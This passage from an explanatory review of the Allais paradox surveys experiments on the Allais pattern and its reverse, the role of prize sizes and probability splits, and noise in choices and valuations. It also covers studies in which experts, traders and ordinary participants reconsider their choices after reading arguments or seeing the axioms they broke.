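| Raising the middle prize by a tenth of the top prize | +2.2 points |
| Real payment instead of hypothetical | −9.8 points, but uncertain |
| Students instead of other participants | close to zero |

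(The paper's text describes the effects of prize size as per 1% increase. The regression uses the logarithm of the prize, so the effects are much smaller than that, as in the table.)

How an experimenter describes the lotteries strongly affects how often the pattern appears. When Conlisk offered hypothetical prizes in the millions and stated the chances as plain probabilities, 44% of participants showed the Allais pattern and 7% showed the reverse. When he described the same lotteries in three steps, the figures were 11% and 17%. Paul Carlin got a similar drop in 1990, from 42% to 14%, by stating the chances as frequencies. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that these formats make the problem easier to think through.

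The size of the middle prize affects how often the pattern appears, because few people take a sure prize that is far below the top one. In Chinn-Ping Fan's experiments with real prizes of up to about $6, 4% of participants showed the Allais pattern when the middle prize was a fifth of the top prize, and 27% did when it was nine-tenths.

The effect of real payment is less certain. In two small studies from the 1990s, with 20 and 25 people in each group, the frequency of the Allais pattern fell from 35% to 15% and from 32% to 8% when participants were paid. Larger studies have found little change or a small increase. The regression estimate of −9.8 points is not distinguishable from zero after allowing for similarities between experiments in the same article.

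### The probability triangle and the reverse pattern

Economists plot Allais's gambles on a graph that also helps to explain the 17 experiments with the opposite result. The horizontal axis shows the chance of winning nothing, and the vertical axis shows the chance of winning the top prize. These two chances cannot add up to more than 1, so the possible gambles form a right-angled triangle. Each corner is a certain outcome: the middle prize at the bottom left, nothing at the bottom right and the top prize at the top.

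Allais's option A is in the bottom left corner, and C and D are far to the right. The steps from A to B and from C to D are the same: one percentage point to the right, which adds to the chance of winning nothing, and ten up, which adds to the chance of the top prize. A line joining lotteries that a person finds equally good shows how much extra chance of the top prize makes up for a given extra chance of nothing. Someone who picks A over B needs more than ten points to make up for one, while someone who picks D over C needs less than ten. The lines of a person who picks both A and D must therefore be steeper on the left than on the right, like the ribs of an open fan, so economists call the Allais pattern "fanning out" and the reverse pattern "fanning in".

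In both of Allais's choices, the riskier option takes 11 points of probability away from the middle prize and gives ten of them to the top prize and only one to nothing. An experimenter can split the shifted probability more evenly. Blavatskyy did so in an experiment from 2013 with real prizes of up to about $34 and a middle prize of roughly 40% of that:

| | Option | Top prize | Middle prize | Nothing |
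|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| | B | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Second choice | C | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| | D | 25% | 0 | 75% |

The steps from A to B and from C to D now each run at 45 degrees, 25 points to the right and 25 up. Of the 70 participants, 44% showed the reverse pattern and 4% the Allais pattern.

In 16 of the 17 experiments where the reverse pattern was significantly more common, the shifted probability was split roughly equally between the top prize and winning nothing. The exception is Conlisk's three-step version. In 35 of the 38 experiments where the Allais pattern was more common, the top prize received at least four times as much of the shifted probability as winning nothing did. The regression implies that moving from Allais's ten-to-one split to an even one raises the share showing the reverse pattern by about ten percentage points.

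Part of the explanation is that 10% and 11% are so similar. In Allais's second choice, going from C to D raises the chance of winning nothing from 89% to 90%, which hardly anyone minds. With an even split, that chance rises from 50% to 75%, so D halves the chance of winning anything. People who would have ignored a difference of one percentage point now have a good reason to choose C.

That explains why people stop choosing D, but not why so many choose B in the first place. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) report an online experiment in which 2,102 participants tended to prefer a mixture of a sure payment and a gamble to either one alone. B is such a mixture, with a 50% chance of the sure prize and a 50% chance of a coin toss for the top prize. The researchers propose that people trade off their overall chance of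 winning something against how much they expect to win if they do. B and D offer the same chance of the top prize, but B gives a 75% chance of winning something and D only 25%.

Their results also confirm the role of the split by a different method, in which participants stated amounts of money as well as making choices. Near Allais's own probabilities, the average participant leaned slightly towards the Allais pattern, but this shifted to a strong lean towards the reverse pattern as the split became more even. People varied a lot, though, and the most common combination of attitudes accounted for only 15% of observations.

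Prospect theory has trouble explaining the reverse pattern. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, it predicts that a person in Blavatskyy's experiment will choose A and then D, as in Allais's problem, but hardly any participants did. The theory predicts this choice whenever the top prize is worth between about 1.45 and 2.48 times as much as the middle one, and with those estimates it is worth about 2.24 times as much.

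### Dutch households and Japanese twins

Most of these experiments used students. In 2012 Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller published an exception, in which they gave Allais's problem to 1,426 members of a representative panel of the Dutch population and to 223 students. One group faced hypothetical prizes of €1 million and €5 million, another faced hypothetical prizes of €5 and €25, and a third could win those small amounts for real. The results, as Blavatskyy and colleagues report them, were:

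| Prizes | Dutch panel: Allais pattern | Dutch panel: reverse pattern | Students: Allais pattern | Students: reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, hypothetical | 34% | 16% | 29% | 7% |
| Small, hypothetical | 15% | 6% | 5% | 0% |
| Small, real | 19% | 7% | 7% | 1% |

Reducing the prizes cut violations by more than half in both samples, while actually paying the small prizes made little difference. In every condition, the students' violation rate for expected utility was 14 to 17 percentage points lower than the panel's. Student samples therefore seem useful for learning which designs produce more violations, but not for estimating how many people in the wider population commit them. Better-educated panel members committed fewer violations when the prizes were small, but education made no difference when the prizes were in the millions.

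The significance test does not show how much these rates vary. The Allais pattern was significantly more common than the reverse in all six groups, including the students with small hypothetical prizes, 95% of whom made choices consistent with expected utility. A reader who saw only the test result might count that group as confirming the paradox.

The highest rate in a large, broad sample comes from Japan. For *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior* (2015), Shikishima, Hiraishi and colleagues posed Allais's problem by post to 1,199 adult twins aged 20 to 47, with a hypothetical ¥100 million in place of $1 million. The Allais pattern was the most common answer, at 49%. Another 26% took the riskier option both times, 18% took the safer option both times, and 6% showed the reverse pattern. The sample was not fully representative, since about three-quarters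 of the twins were women, but those who took an intelligence test had an average score close to the general population's.

Some answers changed when 174 of the twins were asked again four months later. The agreement between the two rounds was 0.68, and Shikishima and colleagues treat the remaining third as measurement error. But carelessness seems a poor explanation for the Allais pattern here. People who showed the reverse pattern had lower average intelligence scores than each of the other groups, which suggests that many of them were answering roughly at random. The scores of people who showed the Allais pattern did not differ significantly from the scores of those who took the riskier option twice. Identical twins also resembled each other more than fraternal twins did in whether they showed the Allais pattern, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.12, so the answers reflect at least some lasting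 difference between people.

### Separate outcomes and the dislike of getting nothing

Experimenters can weaken the pattern without changing any probabilities by listing one outcome as two, a method called event splitting. For example, an 11% chance of $25,000 becomes a 10% chance of $25,000 and a separate 1% chance of $25,000. Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, tested this with 174 students and hypothetical money. A computer adjusted the top prize in the riskier option until the student found the two options about equally good. Weber counted a student as showing the Allais pattern if the student needed a larger top prize to give up a sure $25,000 than to give up an 11% chance of it.

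| How the second choice listed the outcomes | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Unsplit, as in Allais's version | 44% | 12% |
| Split into 10%, 1% and 89% | 30% | 22% |
| Split at other points | 28% | 38% |

On average, students facing the unsplit version wanted the top prize to be about $14,900 higher when the alternative was certain. Either kind of splitting reduced this difference to an amount indistinguishable from zero. Individual students still showed the Allais pattern, but the reverse pattern now roughly balanced it.

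Splitting weakened the Allais pattern just as much when it didn't let people see the 89% that both options share. Weber's last version tested this by dividing the 11% chance of $25,000 into 5% and 6%, and the 90% chance of nothing into two chances of 45%, so that nothing lined up between the options. The result also counts against the rank-dependent formula, which gives a lottery the same value however one lists its outcomes.

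Weber suggests a simpler possibility, that people count the lines. After splitting, the safer option in the second choice seems to offer two ways to win, and the riskier one two ways to lose. If so, splitting may just push people the other way instead of bringing out what they really want. The 38% who showed the reverse pattern in the last version fit that explanation. Separating the outcomes also doesn't always remove the effect. In Tversky and Kahneman's test with the Dow Jones index, every option paid out over the same three ranges of the index, and 53% of the money managers still showed the Allais pattern.

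Another set of experiments tests whether people are attracted to certainty or are avoiding the chance of getting nothing. In Allais's problem, option A is both the only certain option and the only one that cannot leave you with nothing. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020), in *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty or Aversion to Zero?*, separated the two explanations by changing the prize that both options share. Their safer option paid $8 with probability 0.11. The riskier one paid $10 with probability 0.10 and nothing with probability 0.01. In the remaining 89% of cases, both options paid the same amount, which was $0, $5, $8, $10, $16 or $20 depending on the choice problem.

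Someone drawn to certainty would take the safer option only when the shared prize was $8, because that is the only case in which it always pays $8. Someone who dislikes getting nothing would take it in every case except $0, because it guarantees a prize in the other five. Of the 96 participants, 52% were consistent with expected utility, 14% made exactly the choices of someone who dislikes getting nothing, and none made those of someone drawn to certainty. In an online version with Allais's original stakes and three choices instead of six, 49% of the 153 participants were consistent with expected utility, 20% chose like someone who dislikes getting nothing, and 7% chose like someone drawn to certainty. Random answers to the three choices would have produced each of the last two patterns 12.5% of the time.

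These results are strong evidence against a special liking for riskless options, but they don't rule out prospect theory. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, the theory predicts the same choices that Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues attribute to a dislike of zero. It gives extra weight to a 1% chance of the worst outcome on offer, whether or not the other option is certain.

Replacing a prize of zero with $1 is a better test of whether zero itself is special, because it leaves prospect theory's prediction unchanged. When Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues did this, the share making the zero-averse choices fell from 14% to 3%. When the lowest prize in a common ratio problem was zero, 13% of 198 students in Australia showed the usual effect and 7% showed the opposite. When it was $1, 11% showed each. But in a common consequence problem, slightly more of the same students showed the Allais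 pattern when the lowest prize was $1 (24%) than when it was zero (21%). A dislike of getting nothing probably contributes to the pattern, but it can't be the whole cause.

### Noisy choices and noisy valuations

All these counts use people's choices as evidence of their preferences, but people also make mistakes and change their minds. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* that such noise can produce a common ratio effect in people who have no underlying common ratio preference.

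In Kahneman and Tversky's pair of choices, the first is between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The second divides both probabilities by four, so it is between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Suppose a person obeys expected utility and values 4,000 at 100 units and 3,000 at 85. In each choice, a random error shifts the comparison by up to 10 units in either direction, with every size of error equally likely.

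| | Value of safer option | Value of riskier option | Difference | Chance of choosing safer option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 85 | 80 | 5 | 75% |
| Second choice | 21.25 | 20 | 1.25 | 56% |

The person always prefers the safer option, but scaling down the probabilities shrinks the difference between the options, so errors determine the second choice more often. If the errors in the two choices are independent, this person will show the common ratio effect 33% of the time (0.75 × 0.44) and its opposite only 14% of the time (0.25 × 0.56). Someone who slightly preferred the riskier option would show the opposite bias. In either case, an experimenter will find a difference between the shares choosing the safer option in the first and second choices.

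This argument applies less directly to Allais's own problem. Moving from the first choice to the second removes the same amount of utility from both options, so the difference between them stays at 0.11 × u(100) − 0.10 × u(500). Errors of a constant size would affect both choices equally and could not produce more of one violation than the other. Noise could still cause this imbalance if people make smaller errors when one option is certain.

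McGranaghan and colleagues address this problem by asking for valuations. In one task, participants state the sure amount that is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000. In the other, they state the amount that, with a 25% chance of winning it, is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility, both answers should be the same, because both amounts have 0.8 times the utility of 4,000. A person with a real common ratio preference would give a higher answer in the second task. Noise won't create an average difference between the tasks if it scatters the answers evenly around the same point. In an online experiment with 900 participants, the researchers found no systematic tendency to give higher answers in the second task.

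Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations can be biased too. The noise may affect utility, and converting utility back into money can enlarge some errors more than others. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the prize, and the riskier option is an 80% chance of 100. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the right answer in both tasks is 8², or 64. Now suppose an error is equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit of utility. In the first task the person answers 7² = 49 or 9² = 81, which average 65. In the second task, dividing the probabilities by four makes the same error count four times as much, so the person answers 4² = 16 or 12² = 144, which average 80. The averages suggest a common ratio preference, although the person obeys expected utility. If the errors in the first task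 were more than four times as large as those in the second, the bias would reverse and could hide a real preference.

McGranaghan and colleagues had acknowledged this problem with averages, and they also counted how often each person's first valuation was higher than the second. In the example, that happens exactly half the time, as it should, if the errors are independent. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that this count can also be misleading if the errors in the two tasks are related in certain ways, which is quite possible when the same person does both.

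They recommend returning to choices, but with a stricter test. Under this test, expected utility fails only if a majority choose the safer option in one problem and a majority choose the riskier option in the other. The noisy person in the first example would pass, since 75% and 56% are both above half. Kahneman and Tversky's participants would fail, because 80% took the safer option in the first problem and 35% in the second. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the test to 143 common ratio experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues had collected separately. In 79% of the experiments, a larger share of participants chose the safer option in the first problem than in the second. By the stricter test, only 41% showed the common ratio effect, and 7% showed the opposite.

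The stricter test can also mistake random choices for a violation of expected utility. Suppose two-thirds of a group prefer the safer options, one-third prefer the riskier ones, and everyone obeys expected utility. If those who prefer the safer options never slip in the first choice but find the options in the second so close that they pick at random, 67% of the group will take the safer option in the first choice and 33% in the second. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a standard loose enough to allow for this would allow for almost anything. When they simulated people who followed prospect theory with some noise, the looser standard detected the violation in 3 of 10,000 simulations, and theirs detected it in 9,727.

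In McGranaghan and colleagues' own choice data, the stricter test finds the common ratio effect and its opposite equally often, at 10% each. That may be because they used a wider range of prizes and probabilities than earlier experimenters, who mostly chose numbers that made the two options close in average payout. Echenique and Tserenjigmid worked out what prospect theory predicts a typical person would choose in 3,645 pairs of choices, and the preference reversed in only 383. In the rest, one option was too attractive for a change in the weights to reverse the preference.

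In *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024) used another method to separate noise from preference, without assuming a particular model of either, and concluded that both effects are real. The disagreement is now narrower than it first appears, because McGranaghan and colleagues' 2026 experiment, which used valuations, also found both effects near the classic numbers. There is good evidence that people really do have these preferences in problems that resemble the famous ones, but only weak evidence that they have them everywhere.

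### From hypothetical millions to real decisions

The Allais pattern is strongest for sums too large for experimenters to pay. The largest real prize in the 83 experiments was about $1,700 in 2010 dollars. In that experiment, 23% of 99 participants showed the Allais pattern and 13% showed the reverse. Among 54 people who faced the same prizes hypothetically, the figures were 31% and 7%. Nobody knows how far the results for hypothetical millions would hold if the money were real.

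The violation rates measured with prizes in the millions might well be too high. Almost nobody has experience of choosing between such sums, so people may answer without much thought. Violations among the Dutch panel dropped when the prizes fell to a few euros, which fits this explanation.

The low rates for small prizes are also a poor guide to the rates for large ones. In the small-stakes version of the Dutch experiment, the sure option paid €5 and the risky one paid €6.95 on average, with a 1% chance of nothing. Most people will take that risk, and anyone who takes it in the first choice cannot show the Allais pattern, however strongly they feel about certainty. In Fan's experiments, the pattern returned with prizes of a few dollars once the sure amount was close to the top prize. Very large prizes have a similar effect, because the second few million adds less to a person's life than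 the first, which brings the sure amount closer in value to the top prize. On this account, people with real fortunes at stake could show the pattern about as often as people imagining them.

Knowing the size of the stakes also doesn't help predict the direction of the effect. Allais's problem offers a large gain in exchange for a very small added chance of the worst outcome. When a decision adds similar chances of the best and worst outcomes, the experiments suggest that people will more often show the reverse pattern, but all of that evidence comes from small prizes.

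The Allais pattern reverses for losses. People become more cautious when a one-point change in probability lets them keep a sure gain, but they take more risk when it lets them escape a sure loss. Weber gave 229 students versions of the problem in which the safe option was a certain loss of $250 and the risky one included a 1% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing more. The students accepted a larger possible loss for that 1% chance than they did when the risk raised their chance of losing nothing from 89% to 90%. About 30% of them showed this reversed pattern, and 11% showed the opposite.

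## Experts and people who are asked to reconsider

People who choose A and then D may be making a mistake that training would prevent. Or they may not have noticed that the two choices are connected, in which case a second look should be enough to correct them. Most experiments on Allais's problem can't settle whether either explanation is right, because their participants were mainly students who heard no argument about their choices. Fewer studies have tested experts, or shown people the conflict between their choices and let them choose again.

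### Savage's two answers

Savage violated the sure-thing principle in a conversation with Allais on the sidelines of the 1952 Paris conference. According to Mongin, the historians Sophie Jallais and Pierre-Charles Pradier accept the common view that the paradox came up in this conversation.

Savage described his own answers two years later in *Foundations of Statistics*, with prizes in dollars. He had immediately preferred A to B and D to C, and he admitted that he still felt drawn to both answers. Then he laid the gambles out as 100 numbered tickets and came to see the two choices as the same. He found that he preferred the smaller prize for certain to a 10-in-11 chance of the larger one, so he kept A and changed D to C. He wrote that in doing so he had "corrected an error".

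The episode shows little more than that a leading expert in probability can still choose A and D. Once Savage saw the conflict, he had a strong motive to side with his axiom, and Allais had an equally strong motive not to. In his 1953 article, Allais gave himself as an example of someone who could think the matter through, face an opponent and keep his original preferences.

### Allais's poll

Later in 1952, Allais began what he called a poll. He posted a long questionnaire to selected correspondents and gave a shorter version to members of a seminar he ran in Paris. Most of the people he approached were decision theorists, and the rest were apparently students at the École des Mines, an elite engineering school. He picked them because he thought the choices of people whom everyone accepts as rational could show what rationality requires.

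Allais published the questionnaire in 1953 but did not start to analyse the replies until the 1970s. For more than 25 years he said only that they supported his case. His 1979 account, which Mongin summarises, covers 101 responses that he had selected from those he received. Of these, 46% violated expected utility on the paradox. Other counterexamples in the questionnaire produced more violations. (Allais put the two groups at 53 and 49 people, which makes 102, so one of the figures is slightly off or one person belonged to both.)

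The paradox was a small part of the exercise, and the results for all of Allais's counterexamples take up about a dozen lines in a note. He mainly wanted to measure how strongly people valued different sums. For example, he asked whether their preference for inheriting 10 million francs over nothing was stronger than their preference for inheriting 150 million over 10 million.

The 46% rate falls between the rates for the Dutch students and the Dutch panel when their hypothetical prizes were in the millions. The poll therefore gives no sign that training removes the violations, but it is too weak to show that training makes no difference. Allais chose both whom to ask and which replies to analyse, and he gave no response rate. People who thought his questions missed the point may well not have replied. The two groups did not answer quite the same questions, and the 46% figure includes both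 the Allais pattern and its reverse. In 1954 Ward Edwards, a leading psychologist of decision-making, dismissed the questionnaire as unusable.

Accounts of the paradox often mention that eminent theorists chose A and D. Even a few such cases show that the pattern isn't limited to people who are confused about probability. They can't show how common it is among experts, because a story about a theorist who broke his own axiom is more likely to be retold than one about a theorist who followed it. They also don't show that experts endorse the pattern, since Savage chose A and D but later changed his mind.

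### Executives and traders

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon published a more careful test with 38 business executives. He tested five principles of decision theory, each with its own problem worded as a simple business or financial decision. As Mongin describes the procedure, the executives first made a pair of choices similar to Allais's. MacCrimmon then gave them two written answers, which he presented as other participants' work. In one, the supposed participant chose the riskier option both times and defended this with a version of the independence axiom. In the other, the participant chose A and D and appealed to the value of certainty. Each executive wrote down which answer he preferred and why.

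MacCrimmon repeated this twice with small variations. He then interviewed each executive in person to check that the executive had understood the problems and to discuss the arguments. During the interviews, the executives moved towards the independence axiom.

That result is hard to interpret. An executive who hears a decision theorist explain a problem may take the explanation as a hint about the right answer. MacCrimmon also didn't report how many of those who changed their minds made final choices that matched the reasons they accepted. The consistent answer he supplied was B and D, so an executive who wanted to choose A and C, as Savage did, had no written answer to agree with.

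Professional traders take financial risks every day and quickly find out what happened. In List and Haigh (2005), in *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, the participants were students and traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. They faced much smaller prizes than Allais's:

| | Option | What it pays | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Safe | $7 for certain | $7.00 |
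| | Risky | $10 with probability 0.20, $7 with probability 0.75, nothing with probability 0.05 | $7.25 |
| Second choice | Safer | $7 with probability 0.25, nothing with probability 0.75 | $1.75 |
| | Riskier | $10 with probability 0.20, nothing with probability 0.80 | $2.00 |

The structure is the same as in Allais's problem, except that the options have the same outcome in 75 chances out of 100 instead of 89. List and Haigh found the Allais pattern in both groups, but less often among the traders.

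The traders' advantage may be limited to choices made together. List and Haigh used a third task, in which participants made both choices together and a 50–50 draw decided which one would pay. *The quantum foundations of utility and value*, which reanalyses the experiment, reports that traders and students behaved alike when they faced one choice at a time and differed only in the combined task. *Rethinking Economic Measurement Using Statistical Ensembles* gives the same account and interprets it to mean that the traders treated the combined task as one large gamble, while the students treated it as two separate games.

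Which of these views a person takes makes no difference if they maximise expected utility, but it could matter a lot if they like certainty. When a draw decides which choice counts, the "certain" $7 is only part of a larger gamble, and a person who sees it that way has no sure thing to protect. The traders may have shown the pattern less often because they noticed this, rather than because they valued certainty less.

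As in the Dutch experiment, low rates at small stakes don't reliably predict choices over large ones, and a trader might choose quite differently with a career or a fortune at stake. Traders also differ from students in age, income and the traits that lead people to take up trading, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experience.

None of these studies tested specialists in catastrophic risk, such as people who assess reactor accidents or pandemics, so they don't show how such specialists compare small chances of disaster. Traders are a poor substitute because they see the results of thousands of similar decisions, while someone who estimates the chance of a reactor meltdown may never see one. Allais's gambles also concern large gains, and the usual pattern reverses when the outcomes are losses.

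### Reading the other side's argument

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky thought that MacCrimmon's interviews, which were only supposed to clarify the problem, might have persuaded people. In 1974 they replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Their 29 participants answered Allais's original problem, read an argument against their answer, and answered again. Those who had followed expected utility read a case for Allais's choices, and those who had violated it read a case for Savage's.

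After reading, 17 of the 29 made the Allais choices, and few people had changed their answers. This became the standard evidence that the pattern survives reflection. It is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because the money was hypothetical and the sample was tiny. The 17 make up 59% of the group, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 74%.

Slovic and Tversky's other experiment, with 39 different people, makes the evidence less clear. These participants read both arguments and rated how convincing they were before making any choices. The ratings tended to favour Allais's argument, but the choices mostly followed expected utility. Mongin says that Slovic and Tversky did not know how to reconcile the two experiments. Perhaps people who had already chosen A and D were defending their answer, while people who read the arguments first were still deciding, but nobody tested this at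 the time.

Also in 1974, Herbert Moskowitz let participants discuss the arguments with each other between two rounds of choices, and varied how he displayed the gambles. By the final round their choices had moved closer to expected utility theory, though a substantial share of participants still made the Allais choices. His results fall between MacCrimmon's and those of Slovic and Tversky's first experiment.

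MacCrimmon returned to the subject in 1979 with Stig Larsson. Their 19 participants made a long series of choices and then rated a list of general rules from 0 to 10. Some rules restated the axioms of expected utility, and one recommended certainty in some circumstances. On average, participants rated the certainty rule higher than the expected utility rules. Even the 10 people whose answers to Allais-type problems always fitted expected utility did so. Whether people agreed with a rule seemed to have fairly little to do with whether they followed it. However, most of the ratings were above 5, so the participants may have been inclined to agree with any rule that sounded sensible.

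### Choosing a rule before choosing a lottery

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave people a financial incentive to say which axioms, or rules for making choices, they really wanted to follow. They define a mistake as a violation that the person would not keep after understanding the axiom and the choices that break it. To find one, a researcher asks which axioms the person accepts, observes the person's choices, and shows the person any conflict between the two.

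The main experiment had 110 participants, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University. In the first part, they saw a series of rules, including the independence axiom, each illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it determine their choice or to choose for themselves. If a dice roll later selected that decision for payment, the experimenters followed it, either applying the rule to real lotteries or letting the participant choose.

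People might accept any rule that an experimenter shows them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of independence, you would switch your preference whenever the two lotteries are mixed with a third, which hardly anyone should want to do. Of the participants, 83% accepted independence and 14% accepted its opposite.

The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, including three sets that tested the independence axiom. Of those who had accepted that axiom, 75% violated it at least once. Across all six axioms in the study, participants violated those they had accepted 30% of the time and those they had rejected 24% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

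In the last part, the screen showed each conflict next to the rule. Participants could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter version online with 500 people, which focused on independence. The results for that axiom and its opposite were:

| What people did about a violation | Laboratory: independence | Laboratory: opposite rule | Online: independence | Online: opposite rule |
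|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the conflict in place | 47% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| Changed their lottery choices to fit the rule | 34% | 24% | 31% | 31% |
| Dropped the rule | 16% | 28% | 24% | 22% |
| Made other changes | 3% | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| Number of violations | 96 | 29 | 471 | 216 |

The percentages are shares of violations, not people, because one person could violate the axiom up to three times. In the laboratory, participants who resolved a conflict over independence changed their lottery choices about twice as often as they gave up the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck read this as a sign that many violations are mistakes by the participants' own standards, though they don't claim that all are.

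The opposite rule is a serious problem for that reading of the independence results. Online, people changed their choices to fit the opposite rule exactly as often as they did to fit independence, correcting 31% of violations in each case. Almost nobody should want the opposite rule, so the correction rate for independence is weak evidence that people think the axiom is right. They may have been deferring to whatever rule was on the screen. In the laboratory, the results looked better for independence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

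Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave their online participants a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People with below-average scores changed their lottery choices 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time, while for people with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. So people who were better at resisting tempting wrong answers were no more likely to side with the axiom than to abandon it. This counts against the idea that clearer thinking leads people to accept independence, though the same result could have occurred if confused people deferred to the rule.

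Nielsen and Rehbeck got a stronger overall finding by pooling six axioms. Across all six, people who resolved a conflict in the laboratory changed their lottery choices to fit a standard axiom 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the opposite rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the same data one axiom at a time, gave each person equal weight, and found a reliable difference for only two axioms. One was transitivity, which rules out preferences that go round in circles. The other says that if you pick one lottery out of three, you should still pick it when one of the others is no longer available. Their new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second axiom, with smaller effects.

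They found no such difference for independence, but this doesn't show that people violate independence on purpose. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to see why a choice breaks an axiom when the axiom involves mixing lotteries. Participants left almost half of the laboratory violations of independence unresolved. Some of them probably didn't understand the conflict, and others may have been tired. Across all the axioms, participants left 31% of conflicts in place at the first opportunity to revise and 40% at the last, although that increase could also be due to chance.

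### An argument for each side

In 2023, Steven Humphrey and Nadja Kruse published a study that used Slovic and Tversky's method with a larger sample and real money. They recruited 147 people at the University of Osnabrück in Germany, who took part online and earned €13.05 on average. Participants made 30 choices between lotteries, and two of these choices formed an Allais problem. Tickets numbered from 1 to 100 showed the chances, and tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever option a person took.

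Afterwards each participant saw those two choices again, with an argument for choosing differently. As in 1974, people who had violated the sure-thing principle read Savage's case for it, and people who had followed it read Allais's case for A and D. The instructions stressed that there were no right answers and that nobody had to do what the economists suggested. Everyone then chose again, knowing that either choice could determine their pay.

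| Before the argument | Consistent afterwards | Allais pattern afterwards | Reverse pattern afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, so read Allais's case | 54 | 31 | 2 | 87 |
| Violated the principle, so read Savage's case | 32 | 19 | 9 | 60 |
| Total | 86 | 50 | 11 | 147 |

About 41% of people violated the principle both before and after the arguments. Before the arguments, the Allais pattern was not significantly more common than its reverse. Afterwards, 50 people showed the Allais pattern and only 11 showed the reverse.

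Part of the reason is that nobody read an argument for the reverse pattern, choosing B and then C, and Humphrey and Kruse knew of none. Of the people who began with that pattern, 16 became consistent after reading Savage's argument, which suggests that many of them had never had a reason for their choices. Allais's argument persuaded 31 people who had been consistent to change their choices.

Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais's argument was more persuasive than Savage's, because 31 people moved from consistent choices to the Allais pattern and only 16 moved the other way. This comparison is misleading because the groups were different sizes. Of the 87 people given Allais's argument, 36% moved to his pattern. At most 42 people began with the Allais pattern, and Savage's argument made 16 of them consistent, which is at least 38%. Overall, Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people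 who read it, or 53%. The experiment shows that both arguments can change people's minds, but not that Allais's is stronger.

There was also no group that chose again without reading anything. Some people would have given different answers anyway, as many of the Japanese twins did when researchers asked them again after four months. Such random changes would inflate the apparent effect of both arguments, but they can't easily explain why violations became so lopsided. Politeness towards the experimenter doesn't seem to explain everything either, since the two arguments changed people's choices at different rates. In Kruse's doctoral research, people who read both arguments were also about as likely to switch as people who read only one.

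### Why the two studies point different ways

Nielsen and Rehbeck's results seem to favour Savage, while Humphrey and Kruse's seem to favour Allais. Much of the disagreement comes from whom they asked to reconsider. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered a revision only to people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it, so a person who followed the axiom by accident, and would have preferred not to, had no chance to say so. Humphrey and Kruse challenged everybody, so people could move in either direction.

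The two experiments had fairly similar results among people who initially violated the principle. In the German experiment, Savage's argument persuaded 32 of those 60 people to follow it. If Humphrey and Kruse had presented only that argument, and nobody else had changed their choices, the violation rate would have fallen from 41% to 19%, and the study would have seemed to support Savage. The overall rate stayed level because 33 other people switched from following the principle to violating it.

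The experiments also differ in what they gave people to think about. Coloured circles represent a general principle without showing why someone might want an exception. Allais's argument gives a reason for an exception in the specific choice the reader faces. It is easier to agree that a shared outcome shouldn't matter when the outcome is a circle than when ignoring it means risking a sure prize. But a person who keeps choosing A and D after reading about one specific problem may simply not have followed the argument, so persistence doesn't prove that the choice reflects a considered view.

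In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed several of these features at once. They kept Nielsen and Rehbeck's three stages but left out the absurd rules, which might have made the standard axioms look good by comparison. They called the rules "choice assistants", let participants revisit all the relevant choices whether or not they had broken a rule, and showed what each option would pay for every possible draw. Their main analysis covers 237 people at the University of Bonn and four axioms.

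The four included branch independence but not independence itself. Under branch independence, the part of independence that Allais's problem tests, changing an outcome that two lotteries share should not change which one you prefer. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment 82% of people accepted it, compared with only 40% in Bonn. The whole drop can't be attributed to the missing absurd rules, because the samples and exact wording also differed, but it shows how much people's support for an axiom depends on its presentation.

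Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting and following the axiom, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Across the four axioms, about a quarter of the cases fell into one of these two groups, and 70% of those were intentional. Intentional violations also clearly outnumbered mistakes for branch independence.

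The word "intentional" is stronger than the test can support. One of the four axioms rules out choosing a dominated lottery, and even Allais thought rationality required following it. Yet among the clear cases for that axiom, intentional violations were about as common as mistakes. Herweg and colleagues point out that fear of regret could give people a reason to choose the worse lottery, and it may have done so for some. But others probably kept a bad choice because they had not seen what was wrong with it, and so might some people who kept breaking branch independence.

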